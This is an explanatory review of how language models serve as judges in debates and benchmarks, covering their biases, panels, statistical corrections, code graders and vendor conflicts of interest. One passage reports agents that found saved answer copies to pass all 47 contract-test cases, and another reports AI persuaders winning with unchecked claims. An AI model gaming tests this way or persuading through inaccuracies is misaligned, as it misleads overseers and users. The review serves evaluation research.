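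Heckett and Conitzer suggest adding an arbitrary requirement, such as a preference for countries with seven letters in their names. The economist with more examples to choose from is more likely to have one that fits. In a simple version, the politician announces a random ranking of all the possible examples, and whoever presents the highest-ranked one wins. If 32 cases support one side and eight support the other, the side with 32 wins 80% of the time. Once someone has verified the examples, code could run the whole contest. But the method works only if the side with more examples ought to win. That may be a reasonable assumption for a question about past productivity, but not for one about whether a government has a duty to the poor.

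### Counting donations

Audience members give up nothing by changing their vote, so some researchers measure behavior instead. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had 2,888 people hold a text conversation and then decide how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity Save the Children. Some talked to Claude Opus 4.6, some talked to one of 18 professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years, and a control group chatted about an unrelated topic. Compared with the control group, people gave 21.3 pence more after talking to the AI and 6.6 pence more after talking to a canvasser, so the AI was more than three times as effective.

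A program can add up donations without judging the arguments, and giving money away is better evidence of persuasion than a changed answer in a survey. The effect doesn't seem to have lasted, however. When the researchers offered the same people another chance to donate about four and a half months later, they detected no effect from either the AI or the canvassers.

Donations are no better than votes as a measure of truth. In the team's related experiments on political opinions, the average number of checkable claims per conversation explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness between groups of persuaders, while the number of accurate claims explained only 75%. People could barely tell when a persuader was making things up. The AI's advantage came largely from how much it wrote. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to the speed and message length of human debaters, it did no better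 than champion debaters who had trained against it. Code can easily enforce such limits, and they can determine who wins.

### Rating speeches

*Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 model judges on 631 opening speeches that IBM had collected to evaluate Project Debater. Expert human debaters gave 152 of the speeches, and the rest came from Project Debater and other automated systems, including GPT-2. Fifteen people had rated each speech from 1 to 5 on whether it was a good opening speech for its side, and the models answered the same question.

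The best model judges agreed with individual people about as well as people agreed with each other. The stronger models also ranked the speeches much as people did, but they gave lower scores, especially to machine-written speeches. Qwen2.5 72B gave the human speeches an average of about 4, as people did, but it gave GPT-2's speeches about 1.5, almost two points lower than people did. A contest that had people score some debaters and a model score others would therefore be unfair, even if the model's ranking were perfect.

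Sternlicht and colleagues then had GPT-4.1 write 152 new speeches. The five best judges, including models from Anthropic and Meta, all rated these above the human experts' speeches. People did not rate the new speeches, though GPT-4.1 may well be the better speechwriter. The judges had matched human opinion only on speeches from people and much weaker systems, and they may all favor the way current models write. The human speeches were also transcripts of recordings, which may read worse than text written for the page.

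Human ratings of both sides would help settle this. In *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues collected such ratings from 100 debates between an older model, Llama 3.1 405B, and 20 experienced people. Five raters picked a winner for each anonymised debate and scored it on 11 dimensions.

Code can rank arguments too, if someone first records which arguments support or attack which others. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025) compared models' rankings with one computed from this kind of record. With plain instructions, the models matched the computed ranking best on short arguments, and their performance also depended on where an argument came in the debate. Worked examples in the prompt reduced both effects. However, a false argument can rank high in the computed ranking if nobody in the debate attacks it, so the ranking can't serve as an answer key.

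### The advantage of speaking last

Early model judges tended to favour whoever spoke last. *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation* (Liu, Liu and He, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on written debates from debate.org, using the audience's votes as the right answer. In one set of debates, balanced so that the last speaker had won half of them, GPT-3.5 picked the last speaker in 816 of 1,284 verdicts, or 64%. GPT-4 showed the same tendency, though the researchers warned that later models might not.

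The audience may also have been biased toward the last speaker. In the unbalanced data, a rule that always picked the last speaker matched the audience's vote in 67.5% of debates, partly because the side opposing the motion both spoke last and won more often. GPT-4 matched the vote in 86% of debates, while two of the researchers matched it in 77% and 79% of a small sample. GPT-4 was therefore good at predicting the audience's votes, possibly including mistaken ones.

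A more recent judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, also favoured the second speaker. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) had four models debate 145 questions without a right answer, most of them moral dilemmas. When the debaters took turns, the second one won significantly more often in all but one pairing. This may not be a fault in the judge, because the second debater could reply to the first. People don't always favour the last speaker, and Liu and colleagues, a different team, reported a first-speaker advantage in their detective cases.

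The judge's own opinion seems to have mattered more than the speaking order. Claude 3.5 Haiku picked the same answer to a given question about 85% of the time, whoever defended it. Some answers may be easier to defend, but Carro and colleagues think the judge's existing beliefs played a large part. Swapping sides stops the judge's preference for an answer from favouring one debater, but we then learn little about either debater from many of the verdicts. If the judge always picked the same answer to a given question, every debater would win exactly half the time.

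### Judges that agree with each other but not with people

Miyaguchi and Johnston (2026), in *DS@GT ARC at Touché*, tested whether a verdict shared by several judges can be trusted when there is no answer key. They used data from Touché 2025, a competition in which AI systems looked up arguments and used them to reply to a simulated opponent. Human annotators decided whether each reply said the right amount (Quantity), was well supported (Quality), was relevant (Relation) and was clear (Manner). Six models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI judged the same replies.

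The judges' scores were closely correlated, especially within a model family. The average correlation was 0.844 between the two Claude models and 0.772 between the two GPT models. This agreement made the judges look more accurate than they were. A statistical method that estimates accuracy from agreement between judges put their average accuracy on Quality at 0.687, but their average F1 was 0.244 when measured against the annotators. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a judge passes most of the good replies and few of the bad ones.

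These two figures are on different scales, so the size of the gap means little, but the official results are still poor. A judge that passed every reply would have had an F1 of 0.38. About 24% of all replies met the official standard for Quality, but only 15% to 18% of the replies the judges passed did, so the judges did worse than random selection. One reason may be that the judges' prompt, as published, includes the topic and the two arguments but not the material the system had looked up. If the judges saw only what is in that prompt, they couldn't check whether the material supported the reply.

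The annotators and the judges disagreed even about relevance. In one debate, the simulated opponent argued that the Earth is round, and the system agreed when it was supposed to argue back. The annotators failed the reply on all four criteria, while all six judges passed it on all four. The choice of grader also changed the ranking. Miyaguchi and Johnston's six systems beat the organisers' simple baseline on the judges' average scores, but only two of them did on the official annotations.

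### Tournaments between debaters

Researchers can also use debates to rank the models that take part. Cao and Zhao (2025), in *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need*, had 11 models debate 50 questions from MMLU-Pro. One model defended the official answer and the other defended an alternative it made up, and then they swapped roles. The judge didn't know which answer was official.

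In a separate test, seven judges each ran a tournament of 600 debates between the same four models. The table shows the number of wins under four of the judges.

| Judge | Mistral Large | GPT-4o mini | Mixtral 8×7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 233 | 192 | 114 | 61 |
| GPT-4o | 215 | 191 | 126 | 68 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 167 | 162 | 144 | 127 |
| Mistral 7B | 150 | 151 | 150 | 149 |

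Six of the seven judges produced the same ranking. The seventh, Mistral 7B, repeatedly failed to give its verdict in the required format, so the software awarded the win by default to the defender of the official answer. Each debating model defended that answer 150 times, so they all finished with about 150 wins with this judge.

The result shows that fairly weak judges can rank four debaters of very different ability in the same order, but not that they could tell two leading models apart. The top two debaters were only five wins apart under Llama 3.1 8B, and one of the other judges that agreed on the order was a retrained copy of Llama 3.1 8B.

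A stable ranking also doesn't mean that the judges picked the right answers. In the main tournament, with GPT-4o as judge, Mistral 7B won only 10% of the debates in which it defended the official answer against the much stronger DeepSeek V3. Cao and Zhao count this as a success because the tournament recognised the better model. But if the official answers were right, GPT-4o backed the wrong answer in 90% of those debates. A judge that always sides with the more skilful debater would rank debaters very consistently but be useless for settling their disagreements. On a policy question, nobody could check the judge's choices against an answer key.

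These debate tournaments may still help catch memorised answers. When Cao and Zhao trained Llama 3.1 8B on the test questions, its accuracy on them rose from 50% to 82%, but the trained model won only 46% of its debates against the original version.

### Counting an answer as correct until someone refutes it

*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to grade answers without an answer key when questions become too hard for people to answer. An answer counts as correct if no opponent can make a specific objection to it that a judge upholds.

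One model writes a question and answers it, and the question enters the contest only if that answer survives criticism from all the other models. A second model then answers, and the first either accepts the answer or claims it contains an error. The two can argue about that claim for up to five turns each. Every model not involved in the dispute then votes, and if they aren't unanimous, a person decides. Only the disputed point needs checking, as in theoretical debate protocols.

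Marro and colleagues tried this on 352 mathematics questions with eight models. The resulting ranking broadly matched results from three mathematics competitions, with rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.85. It hardly changed when a single model, even GPT-3.5, replaced the human adjudicators, whose work took about 90 hours.

A model compared 3,779 pairs of unrefuted answers to the same question and found contradictions in 4.2% of them, so at least one answer in each of those pairs was wrong. The share was 14% to 18% for pairs that included GPT-3.5 and at most 0.4% for pairs of leading models. This check misses cases where two models make the same mistake, so the true number of wrong answers is probably higher.

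The researchers disclose that three of them work for Microsoft, whose Phi-4 was one of the models tested, and that another has received funding from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The two models in a dispute can't vote on it, but other models from the same developers can, so GPT-4o could vote on an objection to GPT-5.2's answer. The vote must be unanimous, which limits the harm this could do.

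The method works only where a wrong answer contains an error that someone can check. Marro and colleagues warn against using it for ethics, creative writing or policy analysis. In the preschool debate, an opponent could have shown that a speaker misquoted a study, and code could have confirmed it. But no such check could refute Project Debater's claim that helping the poor is a matter of basic decency. "Subsidise preschools" and "don't subsidise preschools" might both survive every objection, and the rule would then count both as correct.

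## Tests of methods for correcting or limiting model judges

An evaluator who has to rely on a model judge can add more judges, change what the judge sees, correct its scores afterwards, or give part of its work to code.

### What a panel's votes are worth

The argument for panels is that models from different companies should make different mistakes, so a majority vote would cancel many of them. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports that *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga et al., 2024) found that panels of smaller, varied models beat single large judges on six datasets. Kohli then measured how independent such votes are by having nine models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and say whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their majority label was the answer key.

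To see what shared mistakes cost, count each verdict as 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. If k judges err independently and each verdict has variance σ², the average of their verdicts has variance σ²/k. If every two judges' errors have a correlation of φ, the variance of the average rises to

σ² × (1 + (k − 1)φ) / k

A panel of n independent judges would have a variance of σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

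n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The nine judges had a mean correlation (φ) of 0.391, which made them equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes. At that correlation, no number of extra judges could raise the total above 1/φ, or about 2.6. Groups of five of these judges already averaged 1.96 effective votes.

| Task | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best member | Prediction for independent judges |
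|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Likelier explanation (AlphaNLI) | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Better of two answers (RewardBench) | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The panel was clearly worse than its best member on SNLI and at most marginally better on any other task. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy barely helped, raising the MNLI score from 72.0% to 72.2%.

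An evaluator may not know in advance which panel member is best, and Kohli accepts that finding out requires labelled answers. The best judge was Qwen3 32B on MNLI but Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI, so a good result on one task does not reliably predict a good result on the next. The nine judges averaged 67.5% on MNLI, so an evaluator who picked one at random would have scored 4.5 points lower, on average, than one who used the panel. These results are also compatible with Verga and colleagues' result, since a panel can beat a typical judge and still do worse than its own best member.

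Some of the measured correlation may come from the answer key. Kohli deliberately included many sentence pairs on which people disagreed. Where they split almost evenly, the majority label is partly arbitrary, and judges that share a reasonable reading that differs from it would all be marked wrong. But the panel was worth only 2.67 votes even on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, and RewardBench, which has definite labels, gave the lowest figure of the four.

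Choosing judges from different companies did little to make their errors independent. The correlation between judges from the same company was only about 0.05 higher than between judges from different companies, and the most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies. A mixed panel can still limit favouritism, though Kohli didn't measure this. In Pombal and colleagues' experiment, giving GPT-5 one vote in five removed most of the advantage it gave its own programs.

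Agreement within a panel is also weaker evidence of a correct verdict than it seems. When all nine judges gave the same verdict on an MNLI pair, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Sending only disputed cases to a person would miss all of those errors.

### Pulling judges towards a consensus

Some methods use the panel's average to adjust each judge. In *UDA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten models answer 500 prompts and judge one another's answers in pairs. Each judge's verdicts produced a separate set of Elo ratings, which come from chess and rise more after an unexpected win. A small neural network compared the two answers with each other and with the judge's own answer to the same prompt. Based on these comparisons, it set how much each verdict counted and could turn a clear win into a partial one. The researchers trained the network without human labels to bring every judge's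 ratings closer to the average of all ten.

On 100 new prompts that people had also judged, the method reduced the spread between the judges' ratings by 63% and raised their average correlation with human ratings from 0.65 to 0.81. However, simply averaging the judges' original ratings gave a correlation of 0.89, so averaging is the better choice for an evaluator who already has all ten sets of ratings. The trained network may be more useful to someone who can run only one judge, because it seems to need only that judge's verdicts and answers. These correlations cover only ten models, three of them from ZhipuAI, where several of the researchers worked and whose staff provided the human labels.

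The method can also make a good judge worse. Suppose three judges overrate a model by 60, 60 and 0 points because two of them like long answers. Their average error is 40. Moving each judge halfway towards the average changes the errors to 50, 50 and 20, so the total error is still 120 and the accurate judge is now wrong. If the errors had been 60, −60 and 0, the same adjustment would have halved the total. Zhang and colleagues prove, for a simplified version of their method, that the total error can't increase, but it falls only if some judges overrate the model and others underrate it. Kohli's correlations suggest that judges often err together.

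Zhang and colleagues produced a false consensus when they removed the information about the judge's own answer. The judges agreed with each other even more closely, but their average correlation with human ratings fell to 0.51, below the initial 0.65.

### Swapping the order and changing the prompt

An evaluator can remove any advantage from being shown first by asking for each verdict twice, once with the answers in each order, and recording a tie if the verdicts conflict. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested this against other remedies on 400 comparisons from MT-Bench and 200 from LLMBar, which pairs a clearly better answer with a superficially appealing one. The table shows how often the judges matched the human labels.

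| Judge | MT-Bench, one order | MT-Bench, both orders | LLMBar, one order | LLMBar, both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 83.5% | 76.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 74.0% | 70.0% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 73.4% | 62.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 66.5% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 80.0% | 78.5% |

Swapping the order of the answers helped a little on MT-Bench, where some of the human labels are ties, though only Gemini 2.5 Flash's gain was statistically significant. On LLMBar it lowered every judge's score, by 1.5 to 11.1 points. Much of this drop comes from how ties are scored. A verdict that changes with the order becomes a tie, which is always wrong on LLMBar because one answer in each pair is better. If asked only once, the judge would be right on half of those pairs. GPT-4o's 11-point drop is what one would expect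 if about 22% of its verdicts changed with the order.

An evaluator who needs a winner for every pair loses accuracy by swapping the order of the answers. For ranking models, giving each model half a point for a tie would keep the average accuracy of the two orders and remove the advantage of a fixed position, although swapping doesn't help a judge recognise the better answer.

It also can't remove a bias toward a feature of the answer itself, such as its formatting. Soumik gave the judges pairs with the same content, one in plain prose and one with headings, lists or bold type. Four of the judges chose the formatted version more often than the plain one, by 40 to 76 percentage points, and GPT-4o did so by 10 points. Two people who compared 30 of the pairs chose the formatted version only 57% of the time. Software could strip the formatting before judging, but that would be unfair when the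 task asks for a table or a list.

Asking Claude Sonnet 4 to reason step by step before giving its verdict reduced its preference for formatting from 68 points to 49 and raised its LLMBar score from 74% to 87%. Soumik also combined step-by-step reasoning with a scoring rubric and order swapping. The combination gave the best MT-Bench result of any configuration tested, 71.0% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, but lowered Llama 3.3 70B's LLMBar score from 66.5% to 53.5%.

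Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, reports a similar attempt to improve a judge that rated 54 directories of code from 1 to 5. With the original prompt, the judge exactly matched the reference scores for 25 directories. Four rewrites of the scoring instructions did not improve on this. Requiring the judge to write its reasons before the score, instead of after it, raised exact matches from 23 in the previous round to 28, three more than with the original prompt. A model had supplied the reference scores for 39 of the 54 directories.

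### Hiding who wrote an answer

Removing model names from the prompt is easy, and names affect scores. In *Agents-as-Peers* (Margalit, Avram and colleagues, 2026), 12 models wrote 420 questions and answered all of them. They then scored one another's answers from 1 to 10 with names visible and again with names hidden, with the answers in random order both times. Visible names raised some models' scores and lowered others', so a uniform correction for famous names wouldn't work.

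A third round kept the names hidden but fixed the order of the answers. The model whose answer came first scored 0.39 points higher than it had when the order was random. Since the same model was always first, the experiment doesn't show whether other models would gain as much from that position.

Even when models' names are hidden, their answers differ in openings, length, formatting and repeated phrases. A judge may recognise these habits or, as the experiments on preference leakage suggest, favour them without knowing which model they belong to. With names hidden, most of the 12 models still scored their own answers higher than the other models did, although Margalit and colleagues note that some of this gap may reflect how strict each judge is.

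Having another model rewrite every answer removes more of the style, and it roughly halved preference leakage in Li and colleagues' experiment. But rewriting can introduce errors, and it gives every answer the rewriter's style, which might suit one judge better than another.

Hiding names may strengthen self-preference in some models. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Koo and colleagues in which large models favoured their own answers less when they could see the real names, while smaller models favoured theirs more.

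Margalit and colleagues also left each model's scores for itself out of the ranking. On TruthfulQA, models' accuracy had a correlation of 0.90 with the scores they received from other models, compared with 0.54 for the scores they gave themselves. But a model can still improve its rank by marking down its competitors, so this method doesn't fully remove the conflict of interest.

### Correcting scores with a human sample

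In statistical correction, researchers assume the judge is biased and measure the bias. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) gives a constructed example in which a student builds an app that gives written feedback and tests a plain-writing mode on 60 items. The judge scores the new mode 0.08 points lower, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.15 to 0.98, so the mode appears to make no difference. But the judge gives longer feedback higher scores, and plain writing is shorter, so the bias could hide a real improvement.

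The remedy is the one that Dorner and colleagues studied, which combines the judge's verdicts with human labels for a random sample of the same outputs. Prediction-powered inference does this with the formula:

corrected score = human average on the sample + λ × (judge's average on all outputs − judge's average on the sample)

Suppose people pass 64% of the sample, while the judge passes 68% of the sample and 70% of all outputs. The sample seems to contain slightly too few good outputs, so the formula raises the human figure. With λ at 0.63, the corrected score is 64 + 0.63 × (70 − 68), or about 65.3%. PPI++, a version of the method, chooses λ to make the result as precise as possible, so λ would be near zero for a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. The method works even if the judge is biased, but it needs a random sample and good human labels. If the student labelled only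 outputs that looked odd, the sample would misrepresent the judge's usual errors.

Another method uses the sample to estimate the judge's error rates and puts them into the correction formula from epidemiology. Lee and colleagues show how to carry the uncertainty through. Let p be the judge's pass rate on n outputs and t the corrected rate. Let a be the false positive rate, measured on m₀ wrong answers, and b the false negative rate, measured on m₁ right ones. Then

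variance of t ≈ [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × a(1 − a)/m₀ + t² × b(1 − b)/m₁] / (1 − a − b)²

The variance's first term comes from the random selection of outputs the judge saw, and the other two come from the random selection of answers people labelled. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the square root of the variance.

If a judge passes 30% of wrong answers, fails 10% of right ones and passes 70% of 1,000 outputs, the corrected score is 66.7%. If people labelled 100 right and 100 wrong answers to estimate those error rates, the margin is about ±9.5 points. Judging an unlimited number of outputs would reduce the margin only to ±8.2 points, because the error rates would be as uncertain as before.

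| Method, with 200 human labels and unlimited verdicts from this judge | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| Correction using estimated error rates | ±8.2 points |
| Human labels alone, from a random sample | ±6.5 points |
| PPI++, from a random sample | ±5.1 points |

In this example, an evaluator would do better to ignore the judge and average the human labels than to correct the judge with estimated error rates. Lee and colleagues mention a case in which about 200 labels give an interval less than ten points wide, but the corrected score is 0%, so the interval can extend only upward. Fiedler cites a 2026 comparison by Chen and colleagues that also found PPI++ more precise for pass-or-fail verdicts.

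The advantage of estimated error rates is that they may be reusable on new outputs. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the new outputs contain a different mix of right and wrong answers, whereas prediction-powered inference can become biased. But this requires the judge's verdicts to depend only on whether the answer is right, which is not the case if the judge is more lenient towards its own developer's models.

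The human sample therefore has to cover each model separately. Fiedler recommends measuring Youden's J, which is 1 − a − b, for each model and reporting the difference with a confidence interval. For Mistral Large judging biology answers, the difference between Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 was −0.29, with an interval from −0.46 to −0.13, so sharing one correction was clearly unsafe. For mathematics, the interval ran from −0.25 to 0.02, which includes zero but is also consistent with a large difference. To establish that sharing is safe, an evaluator must first collect most of the labels that sharing was supposed to save.

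In Fiedler's simulations, PPI++ with separate samples stayed reliable even when the judge was much better at grading one model than the other. Using separate error rates also removed much of the bias but could leave the estimates too uncertain to be useful.

Fiedler carries all this uncertainty into a comparison by repeatedly drawing random samples, with replacement, from the labelled answers and the test questions, and recalculating the difference between the models each time. The middle 95% of these differences form the interval. If two models have independent margins of ±5.1 points, as in the table, the margin for the difference between them is about ±7.2 points. Reducing it to one point would take roughly 10,000 labels per model. Testing both models on the same questions can reduce that number, but a correction based on a few hundred labels won't show which of two closely matched models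 is better.

### Turning a judge into programs

Huang, Qiu and Sala (2026), in *Codifying the Judge*, had a model write grading rules as code instead of grading answers directly. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 80 short Python programs based on ten rubrics. A program for coherence, for example, measures how far the topic drifts between parts of an answer and subtracts points if the answer breaks off. For each dataset, the researchers tested the programs on 500 labelled examples, kept the best ones (fewer than 20), and combined their votes. Their system, PAJAMA, can send cases to a language model when the programs' combined result is uncertain.

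Across five datasets of paired answers, the programs alone picked the preferred answer 78.1% of the time, compared with 85.7% for GPT-5 with reasoning. They matched an open model with 13 billion parameters and ran 47 times as fast. When Huang and colleagues sent uncertain cases to the small model OLMo-3 7B, accuracy rose to 82.2%. Some of this accuracy may be agreement with GPT-4, which supplied the preference labels for at least two of the datasets.

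The programs score each answer separately, so swapping the order of the answers never changes their verdict. This explains much of their apparent resistance to bias. In a test with pairs of equally good answers, the researchers added formatting, unsupported citations, gendered phrasing or extra length to one answer and counted how often the verdict changed.

| Verdicts changed by | Programs | Programs after repair | Gemma 3 12B |
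|---|---|---|---|
| Order | 0% | 0% | 44.1% |
| Formatting | 23.1% | 13.7% | 10.0% |
| Citations | 20.3% | 17.3% | 12.5% |
| Gendered phrasing | 7.7% | 3.7% | 0.4% |
| Length | 9.3% | 3.3% | 1.3% |

The programs changed their verdicts less often on average across the five rows, but Gemma changed its verdict less often in every row except the first. The main benefit of using code is that it can be edited more directly than a language model. In the repair, a coding agent found and deleted rules that gave bonuses for numbered lists and bullet points. This didn't fully solve the problem, since the answer with added formatting won slightly more often after the repair (53%, against 49% before).

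Published programs would also let a rival check exactly how it lost points. But a developer could train its model to satisfy rules about surface features without improving its answers, so the programs would need the same protection from gaming as any other public test.

### Letting code overrule the judge

A less ambitious approach is to limit what the judge can decide. *An Agentic Evaluation Framework for AI-Generated Scientific Code in PETSc* (Zhang, Smith and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can write programs with PETSc, a large library for scientific computing. Eight of its 14 checks run as code and six use a model. The program must first compile, run without crashing, handle memory safely and follow basic rules for using the library. If it fails any of these four checks, it scores zero and isn't sent to the judge.

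Code then measures accuracy, speed, error handling and readiness for parallel computing, while the judge assesses qualities such as readability and the choice of algorithm. The judge's assessment makes up roughly 35% of the final score. Code can also catch some style faults that an ordinary test of the output would miss, such as the outdated error handling in most of the programs that ran.

In the PETSc team's evaluation, GPT-5.2 was both the judge and one of the three models being tested. It came last, with 32.6 points out of 100 against 39.0 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 38.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.2 could still have favored itself, since a neutral judge might have scored it even lower. The team therefore had Claude Opus 4.6 regrade one set of programs. On the 12 that passed the first four checks, the two judges' scores differed by 1.1 points on average. Each judge gave its own developer's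 model a higher total than the other judge did, by 0.6 points for GPT-5.2 and 0.2 for Claude. These differences are too small to establish a bias.

The split made large distortions unlikely, since 25 of the 54 attempts scored zero regardless of the judge's scores, but a small bias could still change a very close result. If the judge favoured Claude by one point on the criteria it controls, Claude's average would rise by about 0.2 points, more than its lead over Gemini. The researchers also haven't yet compared the judge's scores with those of PETSc experts.

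Wahi applies the same principle to systems that improve their own prompts. One model proposes a change to a prompt, software checks it, and then another model judges it. The software checks, for instance, that the change doesn't tell the system to open files and that the output will still have the right format. If a check fails, the judge's approval doesn't count. If the change passes the checks and the judge approves it, the system runs its test cases again and reverses the change if the pass rate falls.

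In about 50 rounds, these controls rejected or reversed 13 changes. The judge had approved six of them, including one that cut a pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. Two other rejections were partly the fault of the controls, because the instructions for the model proposing changes allowed more examples than the software did.

Mechanical checks can fail without anyone noticing. In an early version, a change deleted the judge's entire rubric, and the judge stopped returning scores. The software replaced each missing score with a default of 3 out of 5. The defaults happened to be closer to the reference scores than the judge's real verdicts had been, so the system adopted the broken prompt. In other runs, agents found saved copies of the answers and passed all 47 cases in a contract test. The same system passed only 68% without access to the answers. The cheating was exposed because the agents passed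 a case with a mistaken answer key, which no honest agent would match. Wahi now plants impossible cases so that a perfect score triggers an investigation.

This is one practitioner's account of systems that use a single family of models, and some of its reference labels came from a model. It includes no comparison with a version that lacked the controls and no count of the good changes they blocked. The pass rate used as the final check can overrule a model judge, but it can also depend on another judge's verdicts, because in several of the test sets a model judge decides whether a case passes.

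## How laboratories and benchmarks handle judges made by competitors

A company that sells AI models can influence a grade by making the judge, choosing it or writing the test. It gains if a judge it made is lenient toward its own models or strict toward a rival's. A company that writes the benchmark decides which questions count and what a good answer looks like, so it can gain even when someone else's model does the grading.

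The company that supplies a judge can also change or withdraw it. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) reports having to switch hosting companies partway through the experiments because the first one retired a model being tested. The switch was possible because the model's weights were public, so an evaluator could not do the same if a developer retired a closed judge.

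Bias and conflict of interest are different faults. An evaluator can measure bias in a judge's verdicts with an answer key, but a conflict of interest depends on who gains and exists even if every verdict is right. A developer whose judge is perfectly fair could still replace it when the results disappoint, and outsiders might never find out. A judge can also be biased without a conflict of interest. Mistral Large had no connection to Google or Alibaba, but in Fiedler's data it was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Google's model than for Alibaba's, and changing who picks the judge wouldn't have fixed that.

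### OpenAI's graders for its own benchmarks

OpenAI wrote HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, and chose its own GPT-4.1 to grade the responses. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, o3 and GPT-4.1 itself both scored higher than doctors' own responses. OpenAI disclosed the grader and compared its judgments with those of doctors. GPT-4.1 agreed with doctors about as often as doctors agreed with each other.

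That check measures accuracy but can't rule out favouritism towards OpenAI's models. To test for favouritism, OpenAI would have to report the grader's errors separately for each developer's models.

Other evaluators can replace the grader. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a version of the benchmark in a UK government collection, lets users pick the judge, although the default is GPT-4o mini, another OpenAI model. *MeditronFO* (2026), a project that trains medical models, used Google's Gemma 4 31B as its judge. On 29,511 judgments that doctors had also made, Gemma's macro-F1 was 0.698, compared with 0.672 for the doctors measured against each other. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was the project's teacher model, so an OpenAI grader might have favoured the project's models through preference leakage.

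Replacing a benchmark's grader can make new scores hard to compare with published ones. *MeditronFO* compared its own grading of gpt-oss-120b with OpenAI's published scores and found that the difference between the graders depended on the type of criterion. No single adjustment could convert one set of scores into the other, so the paper compares models only under the same grader.

For GDPval, a test of professional work such as preparing spreadsheets and legal documents, OpenAI relied on people for the main results. Human experts compared each model's work with a professional's. OpenAI also built an automated grader from GPT-5, and *GDPval* (2025) reports that it agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. (A tie against a win counts as half an agreement.)

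The paper also discloses that the grader agreed less with experts on work from OpenAI's more capable models, and links this to evidence that models favour their own output. Some drop is expected because a capable model's work is close to the professional's, and experts also disagree more about it. But the grader came closest to the experts' own level of agreement on other companies' models, so difficulty probably isn't the whole explanation. Lower agreement could result from rating OpenAI's models either too high or too low. Comparing each model's win rate under the grader with its win rate under the experts would show which.

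In OpenAI's evaluation, the experts preferred Claude's work for every file type except plain text, where GPT-5 led. It is reassuring when a sponsor publishes a result that favors a competitor, but if the judge had been biased, Claude's true lead could have been even larger. In one experiment, OpenAI had GPT-5 pick the best of four attempts at each task. Using human experts to grade the chosen attempt avoided counting GPT-5's preferences twice.

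### Google's mixed and single judges

Google's FACTS Grounding benchmark tests whether a long answer sticks to the document supplied with the question. Google DeepMind (2024) launched it with three judges, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to offset judges' possible tendency to favor models from their own family. The score is the average of the three judges' scores, so any extra points from one judge raise it by only a third as much. The precaution was reasonable, since Spiliopoulou and colleagues later measured family bias in both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

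*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tried seven prompts with each judge on 402 answers that people had labelled, and kept each judge's best prompt.

| Judge | Unsupported answers passed | Supported answers failed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 56% | 5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 45% | 11% |
| GPT-4o | 32% | 17% |

Google's judge was the most lenient, but general leniency isn't favouritism. The table also shows that all three judges passed many answers they should have failed, a separate problem that using judges from different developers does little to fix.

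In December 2025 Google expanded the benchmark. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes four equally weighted parts with different judging arrangements.

| Part | What it tests | Judge | Check described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Answers based on a document | Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 | Human labels on 320 answers |
| Parametric | Facts from memory | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Comparison with a mixed panel |
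| Search | Facts found on the web | Gemini 2.0 Flash | None |
| Multimodal | Questions about images | Not named | Human labels |

The Grounding benchmark no longer uses an Anthropic model as a judge. Cheng and colleagues chose the new judges by how well they matched the human labels. That is a sound rule, but the only Claude model they compared was Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024, while the candidates from OpenAI and Google included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

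The new judges still make many mistakes. The published figures imply that Gemini 2.5 Flash passed about 51% of unsupported answers and failed 17% of supported ones, while GPT-5 passed 32% and failed 27%. If those rates held for every model, a true gap of ten points between two models would appear as less than four points.

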